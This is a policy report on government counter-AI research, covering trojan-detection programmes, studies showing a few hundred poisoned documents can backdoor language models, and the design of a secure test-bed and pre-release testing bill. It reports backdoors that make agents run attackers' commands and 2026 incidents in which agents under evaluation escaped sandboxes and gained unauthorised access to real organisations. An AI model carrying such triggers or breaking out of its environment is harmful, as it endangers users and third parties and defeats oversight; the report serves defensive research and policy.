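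Shared tools matter because researchers can easily overestimate a defence. Many evasion attacks work by calculating which small change to an input will change the model's output most. A defence can scramble that calculation, so the standard attack fails and the defence looks strong. But the model is still as easy to fool as before, and an attacker who knows about the defence can find the right change by another method. GARD's manager said the programme wanted to teach researchers to avoid common mistakes of this kind. He also told MeriTalk that cryptographers had improved their technology by letting others try to break it.

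In March 2024, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that DARPA had passed defensive technology from its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. GARD did not produce a general guarantee of robustness, and NIST's taxonomy still reported no such guarantee a year later. GARD's tools for exposing bad defences will probably remain useful longer than any single defence it funded.

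### TrojAI and hidden triggers

IARPA presented TrojAI to possible contractors in February 2019, and work began in 2020. The first goal was to detect trojans, also called backdoors. In 2022 IARPA added a second phase, which extended detection to more kinds of AI and included attempts to remove the triggers.

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with trojans, and divided them into rounds by task. The contractors got some of the models, with labels showing which had trojans. NIST kept the others on its own computers, where the contractors could not inspect them. Each team uploaded its detector as self-contained software, and NIST ran it without an internet connection or help from the team. The detector had to output a probability that each model contained a trojan.

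The teams settled on two main methods. In weight analysis, the detector looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. This is fast but works less well on larger models, because a trigger changes only a tiny part of a large model. In trigger inversion, the detector searches for a change to the input that pushes the model towards one answer. If a small change works on many inputs, it may be the attacker's trigger. This method needs much more computing but was arguably the most successful in the programme.

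The table gives the best trigger-inversion result in each of the 17 rounds for which Reese and colleagues list one. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

| Round | Task of the models | Models in test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 100 | 0.91 |
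| August 2020 | Classifying images | 144 | 0.91 |
| December 2020 | Classifying images | 288 | 0.92 |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 288 | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 504 | 0.95 |
| April 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 480 | 0.94 |
| May 2021 | Finding names in text | 384 | 0.92 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions | 360 | 0.92 |
| January 2022 | Summarising text | 420 | 0.92 |
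| August 2022 | Finding objects in images | 144 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classifying images | 216 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Finding objects in images | 185 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Moving through a simulated world | 238 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | The same, with a randomised world | 296 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Checking Android apps | 120 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Spotting hackers' network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
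| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 |

Other detectors sometimes did better than the ones in the table. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020) reports that a team called IceTorch reached 0.97 on a further set of hidden models in the first round. The pass mark was set on a second measure, cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers. A detector that always answers "50 percent" scores about 0.69, and teams had to score below half that, 0.3465. In the network-traffic round, the best trigger-inversion method scored 0.65, barely better than guessing.

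The table's perfect result for language models comes from a round with only 12 test models. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute later took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and tested them on 12 other models, whose triggers worked less reliably. Performance varied widely, and the worst detector did roughly as well as guessing. An unreliable trigger can still be enough for an attacker whose target uses the model every day. The same researchers found a much smaller effect among question-answering models, where the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. Weak triggers are therefore not always harder to find, but a perfect score against strong triggers does not guarantee that a detector will find weak ones.

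NIST also tested each detector from three image rounds on models from the other two. Some that did well in their own round did badly in the others, though one group's submissions generalised better with each round. Detectors raised false alarms on clean models too, because clean models can learn shortcuts that behave much like trojans. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow.

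Removing a trojan proved harder than finding one. Several methods reduced the effect of a trigger, but nobody could be certain that a repaired model was clean. Reese and colleagues consider trojans in large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible triggers to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. A buyer can use TrojAI's methods to screen small, specialised models, as long as somebody checks the alarms, but the programme did not produce a scanner that could confirm that a frontier model was free of trojans.

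### SABER and deployed military systems

TrojAI tested models on their own, but an army uses them inside vehicles with several sensors, human operators and other software. A pattern that fools one camera in a laboratory may not work outdoors, or the vehicle may still avoid an obstacle the camera misses because its laser scanner detects it. Researchers have tested most attacks in much more controlled conditions than a battlefield, so, according to DARPA, the risk to deployed military AI remains largely unknown.

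DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to measure that risk. It is building a model red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told DARPA that nobody had a well-developed way to assess the AI systems already on the battlefield. He also wanted to know how an adversary could combine AI attacks with other methods to do real harm.

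DARPA told bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it would combine several winners into one red team, so specialists in ordinary hacking could work with people who make deceptive physical objects. The test systems include a ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The team has to consider effects on more than one sensor. The amount of information it gets about the system varies between tests, which should show how much an attacker gains from stolen design documents.

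This is a good design for finding out which laboratory attacks matter in practice, but it is expensive to repeat because every trial needs vehicles, operators and a test range. The results will probably be hard to publish, because a convincing demonstration would also be a guide to attacking equipment that soldiers use.

### Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research

The British government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO conference on 25 November 2024. LASR is a partnership between the government, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a company that runs innovation programmes. The first £8.22 million came from the Integrated Security Fund, a government fund for national security projects. Security World Market reported that GCHQ, the foreign ministry and the science ministry would also take part,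 and that the government hoped its money would attract investment from industry.

Oxford's share shows what a sum of this size can pay for. The University of Oxford said five departments planned to support a first group of ten doctoral students, while a separate centre studied AI supply chains. In 2026 LASR also invited proposals on the security of AI agents, infrastructure and supply chains. The infrastructure call opened on 21 January and closed on 2 March, which is quick for a government funder.

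LASR has been slower to show results. In May 2026 its home page had a heading for the latest findings but listed none, and it had Latin placeholder text where the doctoral places should have been described. This is weak evidence about the research, since students who started in 2025 were unlikely to have finished and partner universities publish under their own names. But the page did not show what the £8.22 million had paid for. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* also lists a commercial aim for the laboratory alongside national security. The two can conflict when a company wants to sell a method that the government would like everyone to use.

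### How many poisoned documents it takes

The best example of a government and a company working together on counter-AI research is an October 2025 experiment on data poisoning. Developers train language models on billions of tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from the public web. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of this text to poison a model. If that were true, large models would be fairly safe, because even a small percentage of their training data is more text than anyone could plausibly plant.

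*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

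The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the resulting 24 combinations three times with different random settings, producing 72 models. The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The team chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it straight after the first stage of training.

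The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

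Two further experiments tested whether this was limited to gibberish. In one, the researchers taught a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German at the trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned finished chatbots (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) so that the trigger made them answer harmful requests. In both cases, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For one chatbot, this remained true when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

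Each partner supplied something the others lacked. Anthropic's researchers designed and ran the 72-model experiment. Souly, of the AI Security Institute, did most of the work on the German and chatbot experiments, and a Turing researcher helped develop the original hypothesis. The team also used two publicly funded British supercomputers. The AI Security Institute would have found it hard to train so many models alone. A public body's involvement also gives outsiders more reason to trust a finding about a weakness in commercial models.

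The study has important limits. Its largest model was far smaller than a frontier model, and the behaviours it tested were simple. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German trigger. The study also did not test whether a trigger planted early survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a safe and useful assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly warns that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

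The researchers also had to decide whether publication would help attackers. They withheld their code and data but published the result, reasoning that an attacker must choose the poison first, while a defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. This seems right for this kind of finding, since developers who believed that size protected them would have had little reason to look for poisoning.

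### What researchers found in 2026

In October 2026 Hu, Hu and colleagues, a team of Anthropic staff and research fellows, examined whether a backdoor planted early in training survives later training (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents. The trigger was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command on its user's computer. With one kind of trigger, the agent based on their largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on about 93 percent of the test requests. The figure was 52 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13 percent for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor.

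The result closes one gap in the 2025 study but does not show that 250 documents are enough for such an attack. The poison made up 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens, or about 100 million tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. The attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly's amount. Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 attempts makes it look stronger than scoring each attempt separately, though it is a fair measure for an agent that many people use. The other kind of trigger worked on only 10.5 percent of requests in the 4-billion-parameter model.

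*PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters and found no consistent link between size and vulnerability. But that study poisoned the fine-tuning data, with ten bad examples making up 1 percent of it, so it does not contradict Hu and colleagues. Filtering the data may not be enough, because *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoning that can survive such defences. Mixing in clean data weakened the attack, but only if the defender had enough trusted data.

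The obvious next experiment would test whether a few hundred documents can plant a harmful behaviour that survives in a frontier-size model. Only a handful of companies could run it, so a centre would need either a partner with a frontier training programme or far more money than any of these research programmes seems to have had.

### In-house teams, contracts, prizes and universities

An in-house team can use classified information, change direction within days and remember what it learned five years ago. However, government salaries make it harder to hire people, and the team may be tempted to judge its own work kindly. A centre that pays outsiders for most of its research still needs a few researchers of its own, because otherwise nobody there can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

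Contracts suit long projects that must end in working software. DARPA and IARPA both paid several teams to attack the same problem, and TrojAI offers some evidence that this is worth the cost. Its evaluators found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team. TrojAI also shows that a contract need not fix every question in advance. IARPA wrote its call for bids in 2019, and NIST added language models in 2024, after Meta released models that researchers could download.

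A prize challenge is much cheaper. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) offered a $50,000 reward and ran for about three months. One part rewarded entrants for making trojaned models that detectors could not find, and in a final round people tried to detect trojans made with the winning method. A centre could copy this arrangement, because it pays people to defeat the defences. But prize-winners have no duty to maintain their software, and the centre cannot give secret material to anonymous entrants. An open invitation may also attract few people. TrojAI let anyone submit a detector, but fewer people took part than its managers had hoped.

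University partnerships are slow, since a doctorate takes three or four years, but they train specialists whom the centre and its contractors will later want to hire. They are poorly suited to responding to a recent attack and work best for questions that will still matter when the student finishes, such as why some triggers are harder to detect than others.

A new centre with a small budget should probably start with an in-house team of perhaps ten people who choose the research questions and write the tests. Once the team can define a problem precisely, the centre can contract out work on it and offer a yearly prize to anyone who breaks the resulting defence.

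### How research programmes go wrong

The most common scientific failure is to test a defence only against weak attacks. A programme manager should be suspicious if every defence passes, or if the people who built a defence also chose the attacks. TrojAI separated builders from testers, but its largest detection rounds still used triggers that worked almost every time. The experiment with less reliable triggers in language models used models that NIST had trained but left out of the official tests. A centre can avoid relying on weak attacks by giving attackers their own budget and full details of the defence, and by reporting the worst result next to the average.

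Good research can also fail to reach the people who need it. University software often works only when its author is there to fix it. NIST dealt with this by requiring official submissions to follow a standard format, so that other people could run a detector and retrain it on new models after the team that built it had left. DARPA found an office to receive GARD's results, but the office that buys a system also has to use the tools before it signs the contract. A centre could pay one of the researchers to work in that office for a year, then ask the buyers which products they had rejected or changed because of a test.

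Benchmarks, the standard tests by which researchers compare methods, go out of date quickly. The largest models in TrojAI had 9 billion parameters. Its final report came out in January 2026, more than a year after NIST's last rounds, and lists reasoning models, agents, speech and larger frontier models among the subjects still to cover. Replacing a benchmark is expensive. NIST was left with 28,235 models, beyond those in the official rounds, that were surplus or not accurate enough. A centre should budget for new tests every year and retire old ones when several teams get perfect scores. It also needs to keep some models hidden, because teams gradually fit their methods to any test they can see.

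A programme may produce findings that it cannot publish. Some of SABER's will be secret for good reasons, but other agencies could still use a summary that describes the type of weakness without identifying the vehicle that has it. Before researchers start, they need to know who will review their papers and how long the review may take. Sixty days would be a reasonable limit. The NSA's secretive grants of the 1970s would be a poor model for a centre that wants to attract university scientists. Congress could require the centre to release unclassified research unless the director gives the intelligence committees a written reason for withholding it.

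## Building a test-bed for outside researchers

Section 505 of the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2025 is still the most detailed public plan for a counter-AI test-bed, though Congress left the test-bed out of the final law. Under the plan's main terms, outside researchers would get subsidised access, companies could volunteer to lend their models, and other agencies would pay the full cost of their use. Publication would be restricted only to protect classified or proprietary information.

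The text, which AGORA reproduces, leaves most of the design to the director. It provides for access to "qualified independent third-party researchers" without defining these words. Access could mean typing questions into a chat window or examining a model's weights. Vendors would lend models "and associated resources", which might or might not include documentation and computing time. The section has no rules on containing experiments, reporting flaws or protecting researchers from lawsuits.

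### Existing infrastructure

For existing infrastructure, section 505 refers to section 5.2 of the 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The reference was too broad even before then, because section 5.2 also covered patents, health grants and a technology contest for veterans' care. Only two of its items would help a test-bed much: a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), and wider use of the Energy Department's computers and AI test-beds. Both outlived the order, so a new bill could name them directly.

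NAIRR gives researchers computing time, data, models and training contributed by agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation says it launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other agencies and 28 private partners. The pilot has since supported more than 800 research projects. It was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reported that it is becoming permanent. One branch, NAIRR Secure, is for research that needs privacy or security protections. A test-bed could borrow NAIRR's application system and its contacts with universities. But NAIRR exists mainly to help people build and use AI, and its shared machines are unsuitable for experiments that might attack other users.

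The Energy Department (DOE) has AI test-beds at seven national laboratories. They range from single processors to systems with hundreds of linked computers, and DOE runs machines for information at every level, from open science to classified data. Its staff already use the test-beds to attack AI models and measure the risks. However, much of the equipment is for comparing types of hardware, and outsiders often have to arrange access with an individual laboratory. DOE's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)* lists the test-bed at Argonne National Laboratory among the department's contributions to the NAIRR pilot, so outsiders can seek access to its machines through the pilot's portal instead.

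The Pentagon's National Cyber Range Complex is the precedent for a test-bed built to host attacks. According to Eglin Air Force Base's *Test Resource Management Center National Cyber Range Complex Eglin Site*, it can imitate military networks, including their traffic and faults, and has separate rooms for secret programmes. A 2016 description, *National Cyber Range*, adds that users can release real malware. Staff then clean the equipment so it can be used for another event, even at a different classification level. An AI test-bed would need to be able to clean its equipment in the same way if it ran rival companies' models on one machine.

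But the range serves the Defense Department's testers, trainers and buyers through planned events, which suit a week-long exercise better than a doctoral student's year of trial and error. A university range might be easier to work with. The Ohio Cyber Range Institute at the University of Cincinnati hosted a four-day exercise for the National Guard, state agencies and companies in the summer of 2026, according to Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026).

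A test-bed can also get much of its software free. NIST released the first full version of Dioptra, its platform for testing AI models, in July 2024. A researcher chooses a model, a data set, an attack and a defence, and Dioptra runs the combination and saves a snapshot so that others can repeat it. NIST's *Motivation* explains that there are far too many combinations for anyone to compare defences fairly without such a system. Dioptra's weakness is security between users. Version 1.1.0 could check who a user was, but NIST's *Dioptra* still listed access controls as "coming soon". A test-bed needs those controls if it holds several companies' models.

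Inspect, which Britain's AI Security Institute offers free, is better suited to language models and agents. It gives a model a series of tasks, records its messages and tool use, and scores the results. It can also run an agent's commands inside a sandbox. The institute's sandboxing tools deal separately with which tools the model has, whether it can break out onto the host computer, and which networks it can reach. Like Dioptra, Inspect doesn't include computers or commercial models, and a test will be poorly isolated if the operator sets up the network badly.

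### Who may apply

The simplest ways to choose outside researchers are an open call judged by other scientists or a list of approved institutions. An open call is slower, but it finds people NSA does not already know. It is probably the better choice here, since academics broke many of the published defences.

Section 505 covers "private sector" researchers, who could include a vendor's competitors. The word "independent" may exclude those competitors, or only the vendor's own staff. A clearer rule would bar a vendor's staff and competitors from testing its models, and require applicants to declare who funds them.

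Nationality is harder to handle because many AI researchers at American universities are foreign citizens, and showing them controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Barring all of them from the test-bed would simplify the paperwork but exclude a large part of the field. The centre could instead bar them only from material that export controls or secrecy rules cover.

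It would also make sense to match the checks on researchers to the access they request. For open-weight models, an account at a recognised institution and a supervisor's signature should be enough. Argonne has a similar arrangement for querying language models on its computers. Researchers at other laboratories can sign in with their local accounts once Argonne has added them to a list, according to Globus' *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne*. Access to proprietary models calls for identity checks and a signed agreement, and only classified work needs a security clearance.

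### What researchers can reach

Vendors can offer several levels of access:

| Access | What the researcher can do | What it helps to study | Main risk to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Send inputs and read answers | Prompt injection, evasion through repeated queries, model extraction | Somebody copies the model's abilities from its answers |
| Interface with outer filters off | The same, without the safeguards around the model | Which layer of protection stops an attack | Harmful answers leave the test-bed |
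| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Poisoning, and ways to remove safeguards | The altered model gets out |
| Submitted code | Send in a program that reads the weights and returns approved results | Hidden triggers, and the strongest possible attacks | Secrets leak through the results |
| Direct work on the weights | Inspect and change any part of the model | Almost any attack or defence | Theft of the weights |

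The ordinary interface is cheap to provide and gives a researcher roughly the same access as an outside attacker. But someone with the weights can calculate an attack instead of guessing, and may easily fool a model that withstood a month of queries. A government worried about stolen weights also needs to know what a thief could do with them.

Having researchers submit code, as TrojAI did for its detectors, is probably the best compromise for most research on weights. Researchers cannot easily see why a submitted program has failed, but the test-bed could reduce this problem by providing an open-weight model with a similar design, so that they can debug their code before submitting it.

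Since lending would be voluntary, the centre should let vendors start with the interface and agree to more later. It should require them to keep the same version of the model available for the length of the project. Otherwise a researcher may measure an attack in March and find in May that the model has changed.

### Keeping agents away from live systems

In July 2026, three organisations disclosed or discovered that agents under test had targeted real systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated environment and break into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and then gained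 unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. All three involved another company's test environment.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) then had an incident of its own. AISI (2026) found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. According to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes, the attempts failed and the institute knew of no real-world harm. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that, after the first two disclosures, some commentators wondered whether the companies were staging a stunt to advertise their models. The British case makes that less likely, because AISI has no model to sell.

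The failures were different, so no single precaution would have prevented all of them. OpenAI's case shows that an agent can break through a barrier its operators trusted. A test-bed therefore needs at least two barriers that do not share software, and the riskiest tests should run on machines with no physical connection to the outside.

In Anthropic's case, the environments were supposed to be isolated but were not. The test-bed should check its isolation from the inside before every run. A small program can try to reach a set of outside addresses, and the run should start only if every attempt fails. The contract must also say whether the host or the supplier of the environment is responsible for the check. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. A test-bed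 should take the same approach, since each party can easily assume that the other has checked.

AISI's agents did not escape. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some prompts were also misconfigured, but in some runs the agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. Clearer instructions might have helped, but they cannot replace a closed network. Anthropic's models had mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation, and an agent that assumes this will treat a real company as part of the exercise.

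Most counter-AI experiments do not need the live internet. A researcher studying prompt injection can write imitation websites, and agents can install software from a local copy of public software libraries. The cyber range's simulated traffic can make the setting more convincing. These substitutes are less realistic than the open web, so some results will understate what an agent could do, but that seems acceptable. When an experiment needs a live connection, the centre could restrict it to addresses whose owners have agreed and require a named official to approve each change.

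AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025) contains a Pentagon definition that a drafter could adapt. It defines an AI sandbox as a "secure, isolated computing environment" that people can use without affecting operational systems. But Congress wrote it for military staff who are learning to use or develop AI, including people with little technical skill. The same section requires a task force to streamline the "authority to operate", a senior official's formal acceptance of a system's risks. Faster approval is sensible for a training tool, but approval for a facility that runs attacking agents should lapse whenever somebody changes the network connections.

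### Logs and monitoring

A test-bed should record every input, answer, command and attempted connection, and who started each run. Researchers need these records to repeat an experiment, and vendors need them to find out whether someone has copied their model.

Records are of little use unless someone checks them. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company found it only in the July review. AISI's security team contained the incident there within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July, but the activity had begun on 25 July. The institute had no purpose-built system for monitoring the evaluation in real time. A test-bed needs an alarm that stops a run at the first unexpected connection and a person on duty who can disconnect the machines. The logs should go to a separate system where neither the researcher nor the agent can alter them.

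The centre should also prepare to notify victims quickly. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Three days is a long time for an organisation that does not know someone has been inside its systems, so a test-bed could reasonably set itself a 24-hour limit.

Logs also contain researchers' unpublished ideas. A vendor that read them every day could block an attack before the researcher had finished measuring it, and NSA's hackers could take new methods from them. The centre could give the logs to a custodian outside both groups, who would open them if there was an incident or a suspected breach of the terms, or if the researcher asked. Automatic alarms could flag problems without anyone reading the rest of the logs.

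### Protecting the vendor's model

A vendor can keep the model on its own computers and connect them to the test-bed by a private line. This protects the weights best, but the vendor can see the queries and could change the model without telling the researchers. If the test-bed holds the weights, the results are easier to trust, but thieves have another place to steal them from. Special processors can keep the weights encrypted in memory while the model runs, which reduces the risk from a dishonest administrator but does not remove it.

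A limit on outgoing data is a cheap extra protection. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. If a project could send out no more than one gigabyte a day, copying the whole model would take 1,000 days. The limit would not prevent distillation, because a model's answers take up little space. The vendor therefore also needs a cap on queries.

Sometimes neither side wants to hand over its material, as when a researcher wants to test confidential data on a company's confidential model. OpenMined, a non-profit, offered the NAIRR pilot technical infrastructure that lets groups of researchers use each other's private data. Such tools can return the result of a calculation without revealing the data behind it. They work best when both sides can agree on the calculation beforehand, so they suit standard tests better than searches for new attacks.

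### Reporting flaws

Researchers could publish a flaw immediately, tell only the vendor, or tell the vendor and publish after a fixed period. Immediate publication warns users but also alerts attackers. A vendor that controls the timing has little reason to fix the flaw quickly. Security researchers commonly allow about 90 days for ordinary software. The test-bed could start with the same period and shorten it if someone is already exploiting the flaw.

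Some AI weaknesses will still have no fix after 90 days. The researcher could then publish the type of attack, its success rate and any useful precautions, but withhold the exact prompts. The centre should also pass the method to other developers if it is likely to work on their models. A vendor might object that this exposes its own weakness, so the terms need to permit such warnings from the start, provided they don't name the model.

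### Legal protection for researchers

Someone who attacks a commercial model without permission may break its terms of service and risk a claim under the federal anti-hacking law. In 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under that law, but that policy does not bind private companies or state prosecutors. Copyright law also restricts bypassing technical protections, and in 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from that restriction for research on generative AI.

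The vendor's consent solves much of this problem if it is specific enough. The agreement should list the models and permitted methods, and the vendor should promise not to sue over good-faith work. The promise should cover accidental breaches that researchers report promptly, because they may hide mistakes if they fear a lawsuit. A contract is quick to arrange but binds only the companies that sign it. Congress could protect test-bed users against other claims, although a broad immunity would be hard to justify to people harmed by an agent that escapes the test-bed.

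Victims outside the test-bed have not agreed to anything. The operator controls the network, so it should pay for their damage unless a researcher deliberately bypassed the controls. This would also give the operator a good reason to check that the test-bed is isolated.

### Publication review

Section 505's publication standard is generous to researchers, but the term "proprietary information" is vague. A vendor could argue that a high success rate for attacks on its model counts as proprietary. If reviewers accepted that, researchers using the test-bed would be able to publish only on attacks that had failed.

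The terms should therefore protect weights, code, training data and unreleased product plans, but state that the existence and severity of a flaw are not proprietary. The vendor and NSA could review a paper simultaneously and have 60 days to identify specific passages they object to. If they missed the deadline, the researcher could publish unless the paper contained classified information. A small panel that includes academics could settle disagreements over trade secrets. The panel would add some delay, but without it the company under test would decide what the public learns.

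Some vendors would refuse to lend a model on these terms. The centre would have to accept that, because a vendor veto would make every favourable paper less believable. Two warning signs would be a run of papers that deal only with old or open-weight models, and researchers who finish their experiments but never publish.

### Who pays

The following budget is an illustration, and all its figures are assumed. One GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI models, rents for $3 an hour. Actual prices vary a good deal with the chip and the contract, so a centre would need current quotes. Researchers pay 20 percent of the computing cost and the centre pays the rest.

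| Project size | Projects a year | GPU-hours each | Computing cost | Researchers pay | Centre pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 2,000 | $180,000 | $36,000 | $144,000 |
| Medium | 8 | 20,000 | $480,000 | $96,000 | $384,000 |
| Large | 2 | 175,000 | $1,050,000 | $210,000 | $840,000 |
| Total | 40 | | $1,710,000 | $342,000 | $1,368,000 |

A small project could run eight GPUs for about ten days. A large one is roughly the size of the 2025 poisoning experiment with 72 models. That estimate assumes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and that each GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations a second.

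Computing is the smaller part of the cost. Twelve staff at $250,000 each, including benefits and overheads, would cost $3 million a year. If premises, security and monitoring cost another $1 million, the centre would spend about $5.4 million a year after researchers' fees. Doubling the price of a GPU-hour would add about $1.4 million. The NAIRR operations centre's funding also suggests that people and services need a large budget of their own. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) says the operations centre will receive $35 million over five years to run the portal, support users and coordinate the organisations that provide the resources.

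Federal agencies should pay a share of these fixed costs as well as their computing costs. An agency with a large project would owe $525,000 for computing, plus $100,000 if its share of the staff and premises bill were one-fortieth. If it paid only for the GPUs, money meant for outside researchers would subsidise another part of the government.

A flat 20 percent fee would also be a poor way to charge universities, because it comes to $1,200 for a small project, which most research groups could afford, but $105,000 for a large one. The centre could waive the fee for a few large university projects each year and charge companies more. Vendors could also donate computing time, as some of NAIRR's partners do, but the centre should pay for the computing time for any project that tests a donor's own model, so that the donor cannot withdraw it over a bad result.

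## Deciding whether the centre tests frontier models before release

A test-bed that relies on voluntary participation gets only the models that companies are willing to share. Senator Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026, a U.S. Senate bill, would require developers to give the NSA centre access to each frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release.

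Warner introduced the bill, S. 5061, on 21 July 2026. In August, AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) still listed no co-sponsors or further action. The law firm King & Spalding considers the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends (*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, 2026). The idea will probably outlast the bill, because two House members have since proposed a stricter version and NSA is already asking developers for their models.

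### The steps in section 3

A developer would first have to work out whether the bill covers its model. The definition has no threshold for computing power. It covers any model that performs very well, or "could be modified" to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The new risk board at NIST would develop technical tests for this, but section 3 sets no deadline for them, and the duty to give access would apply even if they were unfinished. Developers would therefore have to guess in the first months. The phrase "could be modified" makes this harder, because a developer can train almost any strong general model further on dangerous material.

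If the bill covers a model, the developer must give the centre access to it at least 21 calendar days before introducing it into "interstate or foreign commerce". Access includes the weights, configuration files, and the software needed to run the model. The centre could then run the model on NSA's own computers, without the developer seeing the centre's prompts.

The centre would also open a test-bed to operators of critical infrastructure and the companies that supply their software. An electricity company could find out whether a frontier model can break into its billing system before criminals get that model. Outside researchers and other federal agencies could use the test-bed too.

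Before release, the developer would also have to enter the model in a registry at NIST. The developer could argue that its model does not belong in the registry and attest that it had submitted the model to the test-bed. King & Spalding call this a public registry, but the text says only that it lists models available to the public.

Finally, NSA's director would share guidance based on the tests, covering much the same threats and foreign misuse as the guidance in the Senate's intelligence bill. The developer could ignore this guidance, and after the 21 days it could release the model even if NSA had not finished testing or had found something alarming. King & Spalding describe the result as "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

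### A model released without access

Suppose a developer puts a covered model on sale on 1 June without giving the centre access, and keeps it on sale for 30 days. NIST's director decides that this breaks the access rule and notifies the Attorney General, who must give the developer seven calendar days to comply before taking enforcement action. The developer must both withdraw the model and give NSA access.

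If the notice arrives on 24 June and the developer does both on the evening of 30 June, it probably pays nothing, despite a month of sales. If it ignores the notice, it owes at least $100,000 a day, or $3 million for June. If it then gives NSA access on 1 July but keeps selling the model during the 60 days NSA takes to write its guidance, the minimum fine would reach $9 million, because the bill counts every day the model is available without that guidance.

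These are small sums for a large developer. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day. A House discussion draft from June set penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Warner's figure is a minimum, and his bill gives courts no maximum or guidance on when to go higher.

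The right to cure is also too generous. A developer could knowingly release a model, sell it until the notice came and then withdraw it for three weeks. It would be better to limit the right to developers who honestly misjudged whether the bill covered their model. The right is too narrow for developers of open-weight models, because they cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

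### Problems in the drafting

The "voluntary" guidance is a strange way to set the length of a fine. A developer that gives access on time owes nothing, even if the guidance is late. But if a developer breaks the access rule, NSA controls how long the fine runs, because section 3 sets no deadline for the guidance. The simplest fix is to count the days until the developer gives access. A separate deadline for the guidance, perhaps day 21, would make it useful to developers that obey the law.

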